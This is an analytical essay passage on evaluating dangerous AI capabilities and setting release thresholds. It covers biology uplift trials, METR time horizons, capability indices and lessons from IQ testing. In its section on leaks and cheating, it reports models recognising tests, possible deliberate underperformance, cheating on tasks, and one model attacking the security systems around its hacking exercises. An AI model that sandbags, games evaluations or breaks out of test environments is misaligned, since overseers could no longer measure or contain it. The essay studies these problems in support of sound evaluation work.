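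Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem, because measures that sound alike give different results. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on what they knew about hazardous chemistry and biology, how well they resisted persistent attempts at misuse, and how usable their answers were when they complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models gave answers that were no less usable once they complied. A knowledge test alone would therefore overstate the danger from a model that reliably refuses.

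An AI judge marked the answers in that study and ranked them in roughly the same order as three human experts did, but it scored them 18 points higher for harm and 24 points higher for resistance on a 100-point scale. Overrating harm makes a model look more dangerous, and overrating resistance makes it look safer. An answer that the experts gave 45 for harm would get about 63 from the judge, enough to cross a cut score of 60. Jin and colleagues reply that they use the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. That use is sensible, but a threshold requires an absolute measure.

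### Biology questions and laboratory work

For biological weapons, the frameworks' criterion is how much a model would help a person with little training. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 answered troubleshooting questions better than 94 per cent of expert virologists did in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). To learn whether this ability helps a novice in a laboratory, researchers need an *uplift study*, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without help from a model.

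*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked without guidance on tasks that represented the steps of making a virus. A random half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

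| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts came from a companion survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey questioned 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction.

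The result surprised most of the forecasters, but it rests on only nine successes, five without AI and four with it. The 95 per cent range for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent is the right figure without AI, the figure with AI could be anywhere from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. The forecasters had expected AI to raise the completion rate from 12 to 27 per cent, a ratio of 2.25. The trial doesn't rule out that ratio, but it counts strongly against their prediction that 27 per cent of novices with AI would finish.

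Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In a cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

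*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result for computer-based tasks. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference.

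Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices don't know what to ask and can't recognize a wrong answer. The models in their trial often gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks. Some of the work depended on skills that are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

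Question sets therefore tend to overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory. The trial is also biased, in both directions. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would have stopped some people before they began. But 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine, and a determined person might learn to use the models better. The models are also about eighteen months old now, so the trial probably underestimates what a novice could do with today's.

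METR's article, by one of the people who ran the trial, accepts that such studies are too slow to run for every model release. Four leading models came out during this one. The article proposes a trial every six months to check the faster benchmarks, and argues that cost is not the main obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and one well-known biology benchmark cost an estimated $2.9 million. This plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which a developer can't do if it lets the public download the model.

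The result of even a large and timely trial can depend on the criterion used. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Models' instructions sometimes matched those of an expert teacher across the domains, but the study confirmed in only one domain that models materially improved novices' plans over what public tools allowed. A threshold defined as whether a model can "significantly help" could be read as either criterion.

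The choice of baseline can matter as much. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compares its new model with Kimi K3, another developer's model, rather than with an internet search. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and found nothing statistically significant. Reflection used it as one input in judging the added risk of release. It is fair to ask how much risk one release adds, but if every developer compares its model with the strongest one already available, the total danger could grow a great deal without any single model appearing to add much.

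### METR's time horizon

METR has tried to express capability in a unit everyone understands. It introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)))

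Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50 per cent. If a model has a horizon of 4 hours and *b* is 0.6, it has a 77 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its horizon for 80 per cent success is about 48 minutes.

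AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the 95 per cent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved so many of the tasks that few remained to show where it would fail. METR also had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long they would take a human.

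In November 2026, METR published results from longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the range for Opus 4.6 spans about 13 months of progress. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimization, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

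The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If METR timed three people on each of 50 tasks lasting 40 hours, it would need 6,000 hours of skilled work, more than three years for one full-time employee. Many long tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Training works best where a computer can check the answers, so a time horizon measured on such tasks probably overstates what models can do on tasks that must be scored by judgement.

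People often read more into time horizons than the tests measure. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. That figure was an earlier estimate of the doubling time for the horizon, which is the length of software task that models complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model works unattended for 27 hours, and the model may need far less time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. They may be right, but only studies of models doing those jobs could show it. Models fail half their attempts at tasks as long as the horizon, and real jobs involve colleagues, unclear instructions and mistakes that someone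 has to find.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. A programmer who knows a piece of software may finish in an hour a task that takes a capable newcomer a day. If the people METR timed took twice as long as experienced staff would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The curve fitted to each model's results can also mislead. A model that fails some easy tasks gets a flatter curve, which may cross 50 per cent at a longer task length, so correcting those failures could shorten its measured horizon even though the model had improved. Such errors matter less to forecasters than to officials who need to know whether a model has passed a particular threshold today.

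### Whether capability has a natural unit

Hours may not be a good unit of capability. The time horizon rose from five hours for Opus 4.5 to twelve for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, those ten or eleven weeks of work would have added more capability than the entire earlier history of AI, which hardly anyone believes. If each doubling counts as an equal step, the change is a little over one step, which sounds more reasonable.

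Differences in human ability are also hard to measure by time. A professor may solve in ten minutes a problem that takes a first-year student two weeks, but we don't conclude that the professor is hundreds of times better at mathematics. The time people need seems to multiply as tasks get harder, so an exponential rise in horizons could be steady progress on some other scale. Test results rank models fairly well, but they don't show how large the gaps between them are.

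Defenders of the time horizon can answer that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that completes longer tasks is worth more, whatever we call the underlying quality. That is a decent argument for using task length to forecast economic effects. It works less well for dangerous abilities, because nearly all the danger may come from completing the last tenth of the work needed to build a weapon.

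Statistical indices avoid hours altogether. The research organization Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so one number can summarize much of the variation, much as Spearman's general factor does for people. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

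score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

The value of *a* reflects how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If it is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73 per cent, one two units above scores 88 per cent, and one three units above scores 95 per cent. These steps are equal on the index because Epoch chose this curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The zero is also arbitrary. Epoch once gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7, then 150 after changing the scale.

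An important estimate depends on this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion as being that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and used Epoch's index as part of the evidence. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also refers to a doubling of the pace of progress, though not in points on an index.

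A doubling in the points gained per year means that progress has doubled only if every point represents the same amount of capability. If a company's models gain 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, but points near the top of the scale represent half as much capability as those lower down, progress has been steady. Newer benchmarks could exaggerate acceleration in this way if they concentrate on coding and reasoning, where recent models are strongest, or if they separate strong models more finely than older benchmarks did. Growth in time horizons has also sped up, but those measurements also come mostly from coding, so they are weaker confirmation of the acceleration than they appear to be.

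Besides the index, METR relied on internal evidence that its staff saw at Anthropic. The company redacted most of what they found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it, and the lower end of the range is well below a doubling.

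### Leaks, weak elicitation and models that cheat

The conditions of a test can distort its results even when it is well designed. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which may include test questions and their answers. This *contamination* raises scores without raising the ability behind them. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is probably an example, because Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. Scores can also rise gradually without contamination, because developers keep techniques that improve results on widely watched benchmarks.

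Evaluators respond by keeping some questions secret, checking training data for leaks and writing new tests, as OpenAI did when it suspected that Astra had seen the material in a hacking benchmark. In a test for a dangerous ability, contamination mostly causes false alarms, but it can still do harm if people get used to explaining high scores away. Human subjects can find leaked questions too, as a few people did online in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Anyone with internet access could have done the same, so the leak would tend to help both groups and make the benefit from AI look smaller. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one of the two affected tests.

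Weak elicitation makes models look less capable. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. A company measuring what an average novice could do should count that shortfall, but a company worried about a skilled user would underestimate the risk by including it. METR's article adds that outsiders may need months to build tools that bring out more of a model's ability.

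Refusals cause a similar problem. If an evaluator counts a refusal as a wrong answer, the score partly measures willingness to answer as well as ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents that includes a baseline from experienced biologists, corrects scores for refusals and marks a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the attempts. This is less misleading than recording a low score, but outside evaluators still have the weakest evidence about the models that refuse most.

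Trying harder to elicit an ability can also lead evaluators to overestimate it. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. For hacking, the higher figure may be the relevant one, since an attacker can see which attempt worked. Someone with ten plausible laboratory plans may have no safe or cheap way to find out which is right, so the 20 per cent figure is more relevant. An evaluator who reports only the best attempt would therefore describe the hacking danger correctly but overstate the laboratory one.

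A model's own behaviour can also distort results. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and recent models sometimes mention this in their written reasoning. In a test of conduct, such as whether a model follows safety rules, awareness is likely to make the model look better behaved than it is in ordinary use. In a test of ability, the direction is less clear, because the model might try harder or hold back. A remark about being tested does not show that the model acted differently because of it. Evaluators try to make tests more realistic and to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use, but a later model may recognise a test that an earlier one did not.

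A model that deliberately underperforms would be the most worrying case, because it could test below a threshold it had crossed. METR looked for this when it tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, and the results helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist meant to establish that the measurements were not misleading. However, a model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour, and the checklist depends on the company answering accurately. METR expected the approach to need considerable further work to remain usable as models improved.

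The same review found many cases of cheating. Undetected cheating inflates a score. If evaluators detect it and count the attempt as a failure, they may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Cheating can also reveal an ability that the test was not designed to measure. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the security systems around its hacking exercises instead of solving the exercises. A scorer could fairly have marked those attempts as failures, but they were also evidence about what the model might do to a real network.

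## How far the history of intelligence testing applies to AI thresholds

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have compared AI tests with intelligence tests. Some treat the history as a warning, while others want AI researchers to adopt psychologists' methods.

### Values in the design of tests

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) gives the most detailed comparison. It starts from the idea that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how she behaves and praises her for it. "Intelligent" works the same way, so anyone who designs an intelligence test has to decide which abilities deserve praise. The paper argues that similar value judgements enter AI benchmarks in three ways.

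Values affect the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a popular language benchmark, averaged scores on eight tasks into a single score for "general-purpose" understanding. HELM's designers later added tasks such as detecting toxic language to their benchmark because they considered these uses socially important. Values also affect how much evidence of validity to demand. The argument from *inductive risk* holds that researchers should set a different standard of evidence when a mistake would do serious harm to society. Finally, tests can help to make their own results come true. Pupils placed in poorly funded classes because of low scores do worse on later tests. In AI, investment goes to the kinds of model that do well on popular benchmarks, and the alternatives fall further behind.

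The argument from inductive risk matters most for thresholds, and it supports the decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to add biological safeguards before they had proof of danger. The point about thick concepts applies less well, because thresholds mostly concern narrower abilities than intelligence. Saying that a model can take over a computer through its browser doesn't praise it, although the decision to test for hacking and not for persuasion does depend on values. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept a similar distinction, writing that once researchers have settled the background choices, only considerations of truth should decide the results.

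Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) turns the validity framework of Salaudeen and colleagues into advice for policymakers. It suggests they ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that companies often cite as evidence of "reasoning". A high score shows that a model answers such questions well, which is a narrower claim.

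The brief is mostly about exaggerated claims of ability, but threshold decisions also depend on claims of inability. Bad answers to one set of prompts do not establish a company's claim that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon. Similarly, an official who rejects an exaggerated claim about a model's reasoning should not conclude that the model reasons poorly.

### Whether AI models have an IQ

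In May 2026 the website AI IQ attracted attention by placing more than 50 models on the human IQ scale. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) explains that its creator, the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, groups 12 benchmarks into four kinds of reasoning and averages the results. He converts the scores to IQs using curves "hand-calibrated" for each benchmark. The top model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored about 136.

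A person who scores 136 is in roughly the top 1 in 120 of the norm group. AI IQ has no norm group, so its 136 has no such meaning. Another project, TrackingAI, gives models a Mensa test of abstract patterns. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 141 there but near 131 on AI IQ. Among people, that is the difference between about 1 in 320 and 1 in 50. Such gaps between tests are older than language models. *AI Evaluation* (2014) reports that a rudimentary program for passing IQ tests scored 108 on one test and 59 on another.

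*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also describes subtler ways that human tests can mislead when given to AI. Reversing the order of questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially change a language model's answers, though it makes little difference to people's. Speed often goes with ability in people, but small language models usually run faster than larger, generally more capable ones. The paper therefore proposes identifying the abilities that explain models' own results and then writing new tests for those abilities.

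Wang and colleagues go too far in claiming that we could "confidently predict" how a system performs as a medical assistant from its strong communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, without testing it on specific tasks. AI helped novices greatly with biology problems on a computer, but had no clear effect on whether they finished laboratory tasks. Their proposed framework does end with a validation stage, which checks scores against outcomes such as user satisfaction.

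*There is no IQ for AI*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that there is no single scale of intelligence for models to climb. Nobody has a test for one, and abilities have arrived in an unexpected order. Machines mastered chess long before conversation, and models that wrote good essays could not count the letter i in "inconspicuous". The essay therefore rejects the belief, which its author sees behind many debates about AI risk, that models will pass recognizable levels on the way to danger and that governments can wait for a warning before they act.

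Commenters replied that this standard is too strict for a general factor, because abilities can rise together even if nobody can predict which will appear next. One added that a strong general factor would make warnings less likely, because the separate skills that a catastrophe requires would tend to appear together. Another doubted that anyone needs a general scale, since evaluators can track particular abilities such as coding, persuasion and work on biological weapons. Company frameworks already take that approach.

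Published figures support the commenters' point about correlation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that one factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in models' scores on 12 benchmarks, while the typical figure for people is 40 to 50 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks.

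Some of this comes from progress, since later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the figure fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which is still higher than in people. He also found a weaker general factor after September 2024, when models that specialize in reasoning appeared, but that result rests on only four models. A general factor could also arise because models' training data overlap and developers work towards the same benchmarks. The general factor is therefore poor evidence that models have a single underlying capacity.

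A general factor of this size would make an overall index useful as a first screen. If the factor explains 75 per cent of the variation on a benchmark, scores among models of equal overall ability still have half the standard deviation of scores among all models. About 2 per cent of models with average overall ability would then score in the top 16 per cent on that benchmark. An overall index would miss these models, and a dangerous ability may correlate less strongly with the general factor than an ordinary benchmark does.

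The correlations compare models with one another. A model that beats another at mathematics will probably beat it at coding as well, but it may still fail at something that any human mathematician finds easy. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant information to simple word problems, several models did much worse. The correlations are therefore compatible with the claim in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* suggests that people are more predictable because nearly all of them have approximately the same mental architecture.

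### Errors that can recur

Like Binet's scale, a capability test stands in for something broader than itself, and people easily forget this once the results circulate. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests designed specifically for AI, gives an example. The researchers who made a harder version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measuring "general intelligence", which the benchmarks' creators had not claimed. *The Survey* did much the same to Goddard's figures, but its writers were journalists, while these researchers were specialists describing their colleagues' work. For thresholds, the caveats most likely to be lost are the conditions under which a model was found safe, such as which version the company tested and what tools the model had.

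Scales also go out of date. Krakauer describes how a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once the best ones approach a perfect score, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that economists and governance researchers have paid very little attention to how benchmarks age. Baselines cause a similar problem, since OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 and Reflection uses a current rival. These baselines differ in the way old and new IQ norms do, so the same model could cross a threshold on one and stay below it on the other.

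A model close to a threshold is hard to classify for the same reason as Joseph Smith, whose scores were close to 70. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. If a law had set a threshold at 24 hours, the test could not have shown whether the model was above or below it.

### Where the comparison fails

An evaluator can run the same model thousands of times without tiring it or giving it practice, which no psychologist can do with a child. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of success on each of 100 tasks, a single run has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and averaging 25 runs reduces it to about 1. Evaluators can also measure what extra tools add by giving them to one copy of a model and not to another.

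But repetition reduces only the effect of chance on individual attempts. Twenty-five runs cannot show whether those were the right 100 tasks, or whether better prompts would have raised the success rate to 80 per cent. A model may also detect that it is being tested. Human test-takers always know this, and some have had reasons to do badly. Binet warned of children whose parents had taught them to feign a disability. If a model performs below its ability, every copy may do so in the same way, and more runs will then give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

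AI companies often test their own products. Professional standards make the developer of a test responsible for supplying evidence of validity and the user responsible for judging that evidence. An AI company can fill both roles and also make the model being tested, with a product launch depending on the result. Something similar happened in the Army's preparatory course, where drill sergeants held study sessions for the test they supervised. Outside evaluators help, but they usually depend on the company for access.

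The most important difference is who gets hurt. The gravest harms of intelligence testing fell on the people who took the tests, such as Carrie Buck, whom Virginia sterilized. Wrongly labelling an AI model dangerous mainly deprives its developer of sales and its users of access. The worst mistake is to clear a dangerous model, and the victims would be people who had nothing to do with the test. Critics of IQ testing were right to demand strong evidence before anyone acted on a low score. Demanding that a test prove an AI model dangerous before anyone adds safeguards would protect the developer at the expense of the people the model might harm.

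False alarms do harm people, however. The government's controls on Fable and Mythos in June 2026 cut off every user of those models, and filters meant to block dangerous biology can also block medical research. A company can at least reverse such mistakes by removing a safeguard.

The old arguments about heredity have no real counterpart in AI thresholds. Brigham's conclusions about immigrants' descendants depended on low scores being inborn. But a model's current ability to break into a hardened system matters for its release regardless of how the model acquired it.

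### An example of both kinds of error

Buros, an American centre that reviews published tests, suggests asking how accurate a test's predictions are overall and how accurate they are near the cut score. Few AI evaluations report this. In an imaginary case where 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so more than half of the models it flags are safe. With weak elicitation, it catches only 40 of the dangerous models.

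| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Safe models flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 31% |
| Dangerous models cleared | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models cleared | 810 | 810 |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 2.4% | 6.9% |

Even with the better test, more than half of the alarms are false, because safe models are nine times as common as dangerous ones. The alarms are still useful, since a flagged model is nearly 20 times as likely to be dangerous as a cleared one. The weaker test might reassure a company more, because it raises 130 alarms instead of 170, but it clears three times as many dangerous models.

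The stakes determine whether a test result should change a decision. With the better test, safeguards are worth adding to flagged models if the harm they would prevent in a dangerous model is more than about 2 times their cost, and to cleared models too if it is more than about 41 times their cost. The result affects the decision only when the ratio of harm to cost falls between those two figures. Weak elicitation narrows that range to between about 3 and 15. For a harm on the scale of a pandemic, a test would have to be much better than either of these to justify leaving safeguards off a cleared model.

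Passing a test also becomes weaker evidence of safety as models improve. If half of all models were dangerous, 89 per cent of the models the better test flagged would be dangerous, but so would 18 per cent of those it cleared. A company that kept using the same test would be taking a growing risk, even if the test remained just as accurate.

Nobody knows these rates for real models. To estimate the 80 per cent, evaluators would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous, and only a handful of leading models exist at any time. They could estimate it roughly by recording how often a second team, with more time and better tools, finds an ability that the first team missed.

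### What professional testing standards could add

Three American associations of educators, psychologists and measurement specialists have jointly published standards for tests since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. In June, NCME's *President's Message* (2026) reported that a revision was on schedule for public comment in the autumn. Many of the standards' requirements would suit AI evaluations.

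The standards require separate evidence for each use of a score. A benchmark result that helps a business choose between two models may be no use for deciding whether either is safe to release. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a similar approach from the US standards agency NIST, a draft method for organizations to build evaluations around their own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This is sensible for a hospital or a bank, but a legal threshold also needs results that officials can compare across companies, which is harder if every company designs its own test.

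Under an earlier edition of the standards, quoted in *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), testers were supposed to report the standard error near each cut score and estimate how many people would get the same classification if they took the test again. AI companies could meet the second requirement by having another team repeat an evaluation with its own prompts. They should also decide in advance what to do when the error band includes the threshold. After *Hall*, a court in that situation has to hear more evidence before it allows an execution. The equivalent for a model would be to keep the safeguards on while evaluators gather more evidence.

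Criterion studies are the hardest requirement to meet. The armed forces could compare recruits' scores with how well they did their jobs, but nobody can let novices try to build a real weapon, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes, such as the laboratory tasks in the 2025 trial. Incidents also provide some evidence. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, could find out which tests the model had taken and why those tests had not revealed the danger.

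An independent body should also check the scales themselves. The Pentagon took four and a half years to correct its faulty percentiles after the first signs that they were wrong. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double 15 times in that period. The independent body could retest a few models each year and check how companies convert results into judgements about thresholds, but it would need to see the evidence they now redact.

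Using several kinds of evidence helps only if they fail for different reasons. If two tests each catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96 per cent. If both rely on the same weak prompts, the second may catch hardly any that the first missed. A company would therefore learn more by adding a laboratory trial or an attempt by outside experts than by adding another set of questions. Adding a test also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models and their errors are unrelated, together they could flag 19 per cent.

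Test results should have expiry dates as well, because better tools can draw new abilities out of an old model. An expiry date has little effect unless the developer also decides what happens when it passes. A developer that restores safeguards when a result expires has a reason to retest on time. Developers can't restore safeguards on a model the public has already downloaded, so they should require a wider margin of safety before releasing one for download.

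Publishing testing standards does not ensure that anyone follows them. The standards had existed for three years when California began requiring IQ tests for special-class placement without evidence that the tests were valid for that purpose, and for ten years when the military introduced its misnormed test. Judge Peckham could intervene in California because federal regulations required such evidence. Unless the law or a customer imposes a similar requirement on AI companies, they can adopt only the parts of the standards that suit them.

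### Fixed thresholds or discretion

A fixed threshold can be useful even if nobody can show that it is in exactly the right place. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) reports an argument by Cizek, who compared setting a cut score with due process in law. He argued that there is no "true" cut score to discover, and that following a rational set of rules consistently is what matters. A threshold set before a model exists applies equally to all developers, and outsiders can see whether a company has kept to it. It also leaves a company less room to reinterpret an awkward result shortly before a launch.

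People using discretion also make mistakes, and these are harder to count than the mistakes of a fixed rule, which leave a record that people can use to improve the rule. The Ellis Island doctors never found out how often their judgement was wrong, and working-class children in Hertfordshire may have lost grammar school places because the county relied more on teachers' opinions.

Fixed thresholds face serious objections. If a test result decides whether a model can be released, developers have a reason to train the model to score just below the threshold, much as schools coached children to score above a cutoff. Technical change can make a fixed measure obsolete, as it may be doing to limits on training compute. A rule can also exclude other evidence, as Florida's strict IQ cutoff did in Freddie Lee Hall's case.

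*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes the more basic objection that great harm doesn't require great ability. Leaders of ordinary intelligence who inherit an autocratic state can do enormous damage because they control its budgets, staff and means of coercion. By the same reasoning, a mediocre model that operates a power grid could be more dangerous than a brilliant one with no access to anything. This is a strong argument for limiting what models control, but a weaker one for abandoning thresholds for weapons, because a malicious user may need only knowledge from the model and can carry out the attack without giving the model control of anything.

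The example of 1,000 models can show when discretion helps. Suppose reviewers can overrule the better test, and they judge safe and dangerous models correctly four times in five, with mistakes unrelated to the test's. If they may only cancel alarms, they spare 72 safe models the safeguards but let through 16 dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous model let through is less than 5.5 times the cost of safeguards. If they may only add safeguards to models that passed, they catch 16 more dangerous models but burden 162 safe ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 11 times the cost. Between those figures, the fixed threshold does better without reviewers.

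For severe harms, this favours a fixed threshold as a minimum. A company could add safeguards on its own judgement but would need outside agreement to remove those that the threshold requires. Current frameworks give companies more freedom than this. Google DeepMind, for example, can change an alert threshold after a model has reached it. A fixed minimum would still need regular updates, preferably on dates set in advance, so that whoever changes it does not yet know which models the change will affect.
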